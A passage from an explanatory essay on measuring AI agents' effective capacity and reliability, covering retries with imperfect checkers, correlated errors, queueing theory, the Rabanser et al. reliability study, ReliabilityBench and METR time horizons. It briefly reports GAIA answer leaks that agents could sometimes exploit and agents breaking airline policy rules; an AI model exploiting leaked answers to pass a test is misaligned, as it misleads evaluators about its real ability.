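Real systems fall between the two extremes. In the original τ-bench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and on about 25% in all eight runs. With the same single-run average, a system like A would have succeeded in all eight runs on 1.9% of tasks (0.61⁸), and a system like B on 61%.

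Two newer models come closer to the invented pair. Li and colleagues ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 231 tasks, failed all 20 times on 147, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on only 68 tasks, failed every time on only 31, and had mixed results on 408. Kimi-K3 therefore scores far higher on pass@20 (93.9% against 71.0%) and far lower on pass^20, differences that a buyer who saw only the averages would miss.

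### When retries make a peak dependable

A company can use System A's high pass@k if it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With a perfect checker and up to three attempts per request, System A delivers a correct answer to 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of requests. The other 2.7% fail all three attempts, and the company knows it must handle them another way.

Retries use up capacity, though. System A needs 1.39 attempts per request on average (1 + 0.3 + 0.09). If it can make 882 attempts a day, it can handle only about 635 requests, of which it answers 617 correctly, the same number as if it had tried 882 requests once each. Retrying raises the share of requests answered correctly but lowers the number handled, so it adds correct answers only when the system has time to spare or the company buys more computing.

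Retries are wasted on System B. Three attempts at each impossible request raise the average to 1.6 attempts per request, so the same 882 attempts cover 551 requests and produce 386 correct answers. A company that has measured only the average acceptance rate cannot tell whether retries will help or reduce its output by more than a third.

If a person checks the answers, every retry also gives them another answer to check. For 882 requests to System A, checking would take about 61 hours with up to three attempts per request, compared with 44 hours without retries.

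Most automatic checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 20% of wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the share of accepted answers that are right:

τp ÷ (τp + f(1 − p))

The chance that an accepted answer is right is pτ ÷ (pτ + f(1 − p)), where p is the chance that an attempt is right, τ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For System A, this is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 92.1%. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but raising this percentage requires a better system or a better checker.

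| Arrangement | System A: right, wrong, no answer | System B: right, wrong, no answer |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 70%, 30%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| One attempt, checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 70%, 6%, 24% | 70%, 6%, 24% |
| Up to three attempts, same checker | 90.8%, 7.8%, 1.4% | 70%, 14.6%, 15.4% |
| Up to three attempts, perfect checker | 97.3%, 0%, 2.7% | 70%, 0%, 30% |

The third row assumes that the checker judges each attempt independently. Under that assumption, System B gives customers more than twice as many wrong answers with three attempts as with one. System B can't handle 30% of requests, so each retry on those requests is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker. With unlimited attempts, a wrong answer would eventually get through on all of them.

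The same thing happens on a smaller scale with any hard task. If System A had only a 5% chance of success on some type of request, about four in five of the answers the checker accepted would be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical problems, where the more attempts a problem needed before the checker accepted a solution, the more often that solution was false.

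In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that imperfect tests limit the gains from repeated attempts at coding problems. They took solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them against a much larger set. Weaker models' solutions failed the larger set more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. They then assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed the ordinary tests. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero when the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program. The models are old, but the limit comes from the tests, so it also applies to better models wherever the tests let some wrong answers through.

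A second checker can make accepted answers more likely to be right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the rule that each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by τ ÷ f, which is five for the checker here. System A's odds start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. One check raises them to 11.7, which is the 92.1% above. A second would raise them to 58.3, or 98.3%, but only if the second checker makes its mistakes independently of the first.

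AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, often make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematical problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority vote among more judges can make accepted answers less accurate. This happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. The judges met this condition on the mathematical problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

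Some checkers are nearly perfect. Stroebl and colleagues cite proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal mathematical proof and so never accept a false one. When work can be checked this reliably, pass@k can be a realistic forecast of what a buyer will get, provided the buyer can pay for k attempts and failed attempts do no damage.

### Errors that multiply and errors that coincide

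So far each request has been a single unit of work, but an agent may take dozens of steps to complete one. If all m steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the request is pᵐ. An agent whose steps succeed 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9%, the chance is 90.5%. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps can therefore more than double an agent's output of long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point in defence of continued spending on more accurate models.

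Defects compound in the same way on production lines, so factories inspect parts between stations. Checking an agent's work between steps would also help. If a perfect checker caught each failed step and the agent could retry it once, a step that works 99% of the time would work 99.99% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 36.6% to 99%.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. They sometimes correct their own mistakes, which would make the formula too pessimistic. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. In the evidence it reviews, long runs tend to either end well or derail completely,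 and researchers can't yet predict which. A company therefore has to measure an agent's effective capacity on long tasks directly rather than calculate it from accuracy on short ones.

Independence matters even more when a company relies on backups. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Based on the measured success rate for each problem, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

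Using different models helps less than expected because they often fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve.

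Choosing dissimilar models is a partial remedy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the varied groups gave 9.0 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

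Errors that occur together also make daily totals harder for a manager to plan around. The support agent gives 706 acceptable answers a day on average. If its errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 12, so the total will be between 680 and 730 on nearly every day. But suppose a new refund policy causes the agent to get every question about refunds wrong on the same day. An average correlation of only 0.05 between the outcomes of any two requests would raise the standard deviation to about 80. The average would still be 706, but the total would fall below 600 on a fair number of days, and the company would need staff on hand for them. Recording more days would give a more accurate average, but it wouldn't make any single day's total more predictable.

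Correlation between failures can help when every step of a task must succeed, because failures concentrated on a few tasks spoil fewer tasks than the same number spread over many. This is why System B's pass^5 is over four times System A's, and also why its pass@5 is lower. A buyer should prefer concentrated failures if the work needs an unbroken run of successes, and scattered failures if one success is enough.

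### What queueing and communications theory already cover

An operations researcher could object that capacity is a fixed number only in the simplest textbook examples. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has covered random arrivals and random service times for more than a century.

One of its best-known results is an approximation that the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961:

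average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

In this formula, τ is the average time to serve one customer (not the checker's acceptance rate, for which Iyengar uses the same letter), and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. The coefficients of variation, cₐ and cₛ, are the standard deviations of the times between arrivals and of the service times, each divided by its average. Waits grow with variability, and grow steeply as the server approaches full use. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 2.3 at 70% use, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. This is why McGraw Hill puts the best operating level for services near 70%.

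Kingman's formula can show how System A's retries affect waiting time. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of 0.6 a minute and each attempt takes exactly one minute. With one attempt per request, the server is busy 60% of the time and the average wait is 45 seconds. With up to three attempts, the average service time rises to 1.39 minutes and varies from request to request, the server is busy 83% of the time, and the average wait is a little over four minutes. Retries would therefore increase correct answers from 70% to 97.3% but make customers wait about three and a half minutes longer on average.

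Communications engineers go further and have a precise definition of "effective capacity". Wu and Negi introduced it in 2003 for wireless channels, whose speed changes at random from moment to moment. *QoS Provisioning in Large Wireless Networks* (2018) describes it as the highest constant rate of arrivals that a channel can support while keeping the backlog within a statistical limit. The formula is:

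effective capacity = −lim (1/θt) ln E[exp(−θS(t))]

S(t) is the total work the channel completes in t time slots. E[…] is the expected value, an average over all the ways the channel might behave. exp(x) is e raised to the power x, ln is the natural logarithm, and lim is the value the expression approaches as t grows without limit. The positive number θ sets how strict the user is about lateness. The chance of a backlog longer than x shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−θx), so each task added to x makes that chance about 2.7 times smaller at θ = 1 and about 20 times smaller at θ = 3.

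When the slots are independent, the formula depends only on the work completed in a single slot. For example, a server might complete one task per slot with probability 0.9 and otherwise complete nothing. Its effective capacity is then −(1/θ) ln(0.1 + 0.9e^(−θ)). If the user tolerates lateness, so that θ is close to zero, effective capacity is about 0.90 tasks per slot, the plain average. At θ = 1 it is 0.84, and at θ = 3 it is 0.64. As θ grows, effective capacity approaches what *Cross-Layer Optimization of Two-Way Relaying for Statistical QoS Guarantees* (2012) calls the zero-outage capacity, which is zero here because the server can't guarantee success in any slot.

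The method in operations textbooks would subtract the expected 10% loss and give 0.90 tasks per slot. Under Wu and Negi's definition, the same server can have many effective capacities, depending on how much lateness its users accept. A company could promise 900 tasks per 1,000 slots to a customer who will wait, but only about 640 to one who needs almost every task on time.

The definition also accounts for failures that come together. If the same server works or fails in whole blocks of ten slots, it still completes 90% of its slots on average, but its effective capacity at θ = 1 falls from 0.84 to 0.23 because a single failed block leaves a long backlog. An AI service whose outages last for hours would lose far more effective capacity than one with the same total downtime in scattered seconds. The formula is an approximation, and the survey *Effective Capacity in Wireless Networks* (2018)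 notes that it applies when the permitted delay is large.

Capacity theory can therefore still be applied to AI systems, even though their output is random. Late output, including delays from retries, fits the theory well, but two features of AI work fit it less well.

First, the theory assumes that a failed unit stays in the queue until the server succeeds. A wireless channel eventually recovers, and the lost data gets through. System B will never succeed on 30% of its tasks, so in a strict queue the first such request would block everything behind it. A company has to limit the attempts on each request and send elsewhere any that still fail.

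The second problem is wrong output that nobody notices. In a communications network, the receiver can usually detect damaged data and ask for it again. But a wrong answer from an AI system leaves the queue just as a right one does, so S(t) counts it as completed work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed a record and then ended the conversation normally. A monitor that looked only for these two signs would have counted that 81% as completed work.

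If System A finishes one answer in every slot and nobody checks its work, its effective capacity by Wu and Negi's formula is 1.00 at every value of θ, although 30% of its answers are wrong. With the checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers, effective capacity for a user who tolerates lateness is 0.76, including 0.06 from wrong answers the checker accepted. A company could count only correct answers in S(t), but it would first have to identify them.

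## Experiments with repeated runs, reworded requests and tool faults

An AI agent may score lower in ordinary use than on a benchmark, because customers phrase requests in their own way, tools sometimes fail, and a request that succeeds today may fail tomorrow. The most detailed measurements come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the source of the (2p − 1)² consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean limited harm when something goes wrong. Losses from changed conditions, unlike inconsistency between runs, can be deducted from a benchmark score, much like the hour a day that Frito-Lay loses to breakdowns and late parts.

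### The tests and their answer keys

The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. An agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

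Each agent first attempted every task several times under identical conditions. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- **Faults.** The test software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests.
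- **Formats.** Tools returned the same information in a different layout, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the main results use only 26, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's description of the benchmark lists what was wrong with them. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's own policy said it must not cancel. Other tasks were impossible because they asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

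These errors made a large difference to the scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 72.3% on the 26 sound tasks and 49.6% on all 50, according to Princeton University. A buyer who saw only the lower score would have blamed the agent for mistakes in the answer keys. The faulty keys also affected the reliability measures. An agent that was right and confident looked overconfident if the key was wrong, and a task that no agent could pass counted as a perfectly consistent failure.

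GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its results, describes three leaks: the folder with each task's files also contained the correct answer, some folder names revealed which benchmark was running, and copies of the answers were available online. For the final version, the team closed these leaks and fixed faults that had hindered agents, including a missing component that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. All the GAIA figures below come from that version.

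### Rewording and faults as deductions

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under the original conditions

They cap the ratio at 1. Multiplying a benchmark score by the ratio gives the score under the changed conditions, so the ratio works like the factors in OEE.

In Princeton University's GAIA results, the 15 models kept on average 82% of their accuracy when questions were reworded, 97% when tools failed and 98% when tools changed their format. The share kept after rewording ranged from 66% to 100%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, kept 88%, so its score of 79.2% would fall to about 70% on reworded questions.

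The model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA lost more. Its accuracy fell from 68.5% with the original wording to about 53% after rewording, a ratio of 0.77. Its robustness score was still 0.91 because the team averages the ratios for faults (0.99), formats (0.98) and wording (0.77). OEE would multiply them. If the three losses are independent, a company that faced all of them at once would keep about 75% of the benchmark accuracy. Multiplying the ratios gives a better guide to effective capacity, since handling timeouts well doesn't help a customer whose phrasing the agent misreads.

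Rewording requests reduced accuracy less on τ-bench than on GAIA. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy, and GPT-5.2 lost 13%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking tools allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading rarely matters. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search and so spoil every later step.

A company should make these deductions only from a benchmark score. The invented support agent's 80% acceptance rate came from real customers' requests, which already included typos and odd phrasing, so multiplying it by 0.82 would count the same loss twice.

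The rewording figures also depend on how well GPT-4o preserved the difficulty of each task. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other versions may have become harder in less obvious ways. The cap also adds a small bias, because it removes chance gains from rewording but keeps chance losses.

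The result for faults is weaker than it looks, because the test software dealt with most of them before the agent could notice. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that returned an error to the agent was therefore:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent that made ten calls would hit an error in about 19% of its tasks. Many companies' software also retries failed calls, so this may be a fair model of normal conditions, but we can learn little from it about longer outages. Even under these mild conditions, one of the 15 models kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy.

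### When the agent has to handle the fault

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, used a harsher test, in which error messages went straight to the agent. It covers 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checks the final state of the system rather than the agent's wording. Gupta describes the results as a "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = the average chance that all k runs of a task succeed, at rewording level ε and fault level λ

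At ε = 0.1, the test replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the customer's conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrased requests, added irrelevant details and included corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, about 15% to 20% of tool calls failed.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of 160 runs at ε = 0 and 88.1% of 160 runs at ε = 0.2, so failures rose from 5 to 19. Because half the runs at each level included injected faults, even the 96.9% was not a score under ideal conditions.

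Gupta compared ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and using a tool, with Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and by 10 points with Reflexion. Gupta reports the same two falls for rewording, so the experiment does not support the paper's claim that faults did more harm. Among the types of fault, limits on the number of requests lowered the success rate most, to 2.5 points below the rate for a mixture of faults.

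The recovery figures are more useful for estimating capacity. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Each fault led to an average of 1.2 extra tool calls with ReAct and 1.8 with Reflexion. An agent takes longer to answer when it recovers from a fault, and fails to give an acceptable answer when it doesn't. A success rate reflects only the failures, so a company that recorded nothing else would overestimate how many requests the agent could handle in a day.

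These are small experiments with old models. ReAct's success rate for travel bookings without faults was 87.5%, which matches seven successes in eight runs, so there may have been only one failure. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for about the same reliability, but neither model is worth buying now. The design has more lasting value because it tests rewording and faults together, which could show whether the two losses in reliability multiply or make each other worse.

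But the three variables in R(k, ε, λ) play different roles in the capacity model. Rewording (ε) and tool faults (λ) are operating conditions, and at k = 1 the surface gives the expected success rate under them. Raising k keeps those conditions the same but requires more successes in a row. Gupta also defines a single "volume" under the whole surface, which would be hard to use as a capacity because it combines the operating conditions with the required number of consecutive successes.

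### Why inconsistency is not a deduction

GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, averaged over repeated runs, and had an outcome consistency of 0.60. That average already includes every failure, so multiplying the two numbers to get an effective capacity of 38% would be meaningless. Outcome consistency only adds information about how the failures are distributed across tasks, which is how System A and System B differed.

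A task that an agent completes in four runs out of five should score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for outcome consistency. An early version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, because it divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always slightly smaller. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reported outcome consistency of between 30% and 75% when they announced the preprint. The corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87, so agents are still inconsistent, but less so than the preprint suggested.

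The paper describes five runs of each of 26 τ-bench tasks, or 130 runs, but no number of successes out of 130 rounds to GPT-5.5's published accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs per task would match, with 62 successes out of 78. The consistency scores also fit three runs per task. The last column of the table gives the number of tasks with mixed results, calculated from those scores. The other figures come from the tracker, including its pages for Google's models and Claude 3 Haiku.

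| Model and release date | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability | τ-bench tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 7 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 | 10 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 | 8 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 | 6 of 26 |
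| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 5 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 of 26 |

GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks and failed every time on two or three. Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on only slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5, but it failed every time on at least 16. The two models have similar consistency scores (0.83 and 0.76), but GPT-5.5 would be much more useful to an airline. With only 26 tasks, a difference of one or two in the last column could be chance.

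One of the study's more surprising findings is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.84 was as high as any other model's. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be part of the reason, but the formula also gives high scores to models that nearly always fail. If a model's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². On GAIA, this minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and only 0.07 for GPT-5.5.

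The temperature settings also make this comparison less fair. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so they ran on their defaults. Some of the extra variation in larger models may therefore come from the settings. The models that ran at zero may be less consistent in real use, because companies often choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

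The study also measures whether an agent takes the same steps each time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. The change in order doesn't affect a count of acceptable answers, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

Variation in time and cost affects capacity. The team scores it as exp(−CV), where CV is the coefficient of variation, averaged over measures such as time, cost and number of calls. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, so its resource use typically varied by about 49% of the average between runs of the same question. If its running time varied by that much and requests arrived at random, Kingman's formula would give an average wait about 24% longer than for a server that always took the same time. Standard queueing theory can therefore handle this kind of inconsistency. For most models, resource use also became less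 predictable as GAIA questions got harder, so a harder mix of work can make a queue both longer and more erratic.

### Can agents point out their own failures?

After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. Two measures compare these ratings with the results. Calibration is high if answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time:

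calibration = 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy

The team sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and weights it by the number of answers there. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

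An agent can have good calibration but useless discrimination. If it is right on 80% of tasks and always states a confidence of 80%, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't show which answers to check. Google's Flash models moved in this direction on GAIA, where calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Across all the models, calibration improved on both benchmarks, but discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72.

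Discrimination matters more than calibration for a company that has to find bad answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 for discrimination on τ-bench, so if staff checked the 20% of its answers with the lowest confidence, they would find hardly more mistakes than in a random 20%. Better calibration would help the company forecast how many answers will be bad, but the company could also estimate that from a sample.

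The confidence ratings came from a single question put to the system at the end of each task. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary users of commercial models have few other options. A separate model that reads the whole record of a task might give better ratings, at extra cost.

### Failures that cost more than others

Unlike a plain count of bad answers, the study's safety score takes severity into account. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

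safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and customers who try to talk the agent out of a policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%, a much larger improvement than one would expect from their consistency scores. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

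The team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. A test of this size would probably miss one too. Even if an agent completed 78 runs without a severe failure, its true rate of severe failures could still be nearly 4%, or over 30 a day for the invented support agent. GPT-4o judged the violations, so the scores also include that model's mistakes.

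### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability is measured by a score that combines calibration and discrimination. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was ten percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 13 months earlier, but its reliability was only 0.01 higher. According to the tracker, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

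Part of the lag in reliability comes from the scale. Claude 3 Haiku failed four-fifths of its τ-bench runs and still scored 0.70 for reliability, so later models could gain at most 0.30. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score has closed on each measure. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the gap closed by about 74% for accuracy and about 62% for reliability. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, it closed by 76% for accuracy and about half for reliability. Measured this way, reliability lagged clearly on GAIA's open-ended questions and only a little on τ-bench's structured customer service tasks.

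The evidence is also narrow, because the team used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. Changing the scaffold can affect results more than several months of progress in models. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% with the general-purpose scaffold that the team used for GAIA and 42.2% with one built for the benchmark. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, the same model scored 77.8% at a lower cost. After also correcting some grading errors, Princeton University declared the benchmark solved. Nobody has published the reliability measures for the same model in several scaffolds, so the scaffold may cause some of the losses described here, and a company could remove those without waiting for a better model.

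### Would a capable enough agent need a reliability score?

One objection is that measuring reliability separately from accuracy is redundant. An agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. If accuracy keeps rising, the separate measures should eventually add no information.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder ones. While agents are imperfect, two can have the same accuracy and still differ as System A and System B do. Accuracy on a benchmark also can't show how an agent will respond to a change in wording.

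The objection quickly gets stronger as accuracy (a) rises, because outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it is worth measuring. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and to 0.96 at 99%, where measuring consistency adds little information. The objection holds only if accuracy is measured under the conditions in which the agent will work. An agent that scores 99% on a benchmark's original wording could still fail often with real customers.

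For now, evidence from newer models supports reporting design capacity and effective capacity separately. The Princeton results stop at May 2026, but in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar averages and very different consistency. Both averages were below 60%, though, where the objection is weakest.

The remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy would be enough. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. At 882 requests a day, the support agent would give about nine bad answers a day at 99% accuracy, about one a day at 99.9%, and about one every four months at 99.999%. A shop answering questions about deliveries could probably accept nine a day, even if it couldn't predict them. An agent with the power to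 issue large refunds might need 99.999%.

The authors also acknowledge that the trend in their own data could prove them wrong. If it continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

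## Time horizons at 50% and 80% success, in tests and inside AI companies

How often an agent succeeds depends heavily on how long its tasks are. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore measures agents by their time horizon, which is the estimated task length at which an agent would succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%.

A time horizon describes the size of a single task an AI system can do, and doesn't measure how many tasks it can do per day. This makes it more like the weight limit of a lift than the hourly output of a dough machine. The size is the time the task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

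### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. The version METR used until mid-2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program scores each attempt as pass or fail.

METR first needs a human time for every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. For the 29% of tasks without valid human times, METR used an expert's estimate.

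Each agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task of human length t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

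At 50%, the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% it is 1/4.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 and now long out of date, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two lengths gives β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137/25), or about 0.8, which can be used in the formula to calculate the task length at any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Length of task on GPT-5's curve |
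|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | under 2 seconds |

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of about two hours therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On most of these tasks, GPT-5 resembled System B, the invented agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Retries could help only with the mixed third, and a company that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could safely give it work well beyond the 80% horizon.

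### Why the 99% figure is not a measurement

METR would endorse only the estimates in the table's 50% and 80% rows. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a single broken task could change the result.

The shape of the curve is also a problem, because a logistic curve approaches 100% success quickly as tasks get shorter, while real models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. METR also tried a curve that can never rise above 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. That curve has no 99.9% horizon. The half-minute and two-second figures for GPT-5 therefore come from the choice of formula, and we can't determine from the data whether the true horizons are minutes or seconds long, or whether they exist at all.

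Failures on easy tasks can distort the 50% and 80% figures. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve fell more steeply as tasks got longer. Fitting other reasonable curves to recent models' results lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so METR's standard curve probably exaggerates the gap between the two.

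A re-analysis by statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, casts more doubt on horizons of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to show how difficulty rises with human time. They also allowed for similar tasks being easy or hard together. Their method was better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fitting.

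They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements. GPT-5's horizons at 80%, 90% and 95% all fall within this flat range, so a slightly different success rate or a few more passes could change any of them by a large factor.

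### The estimates in November 2026

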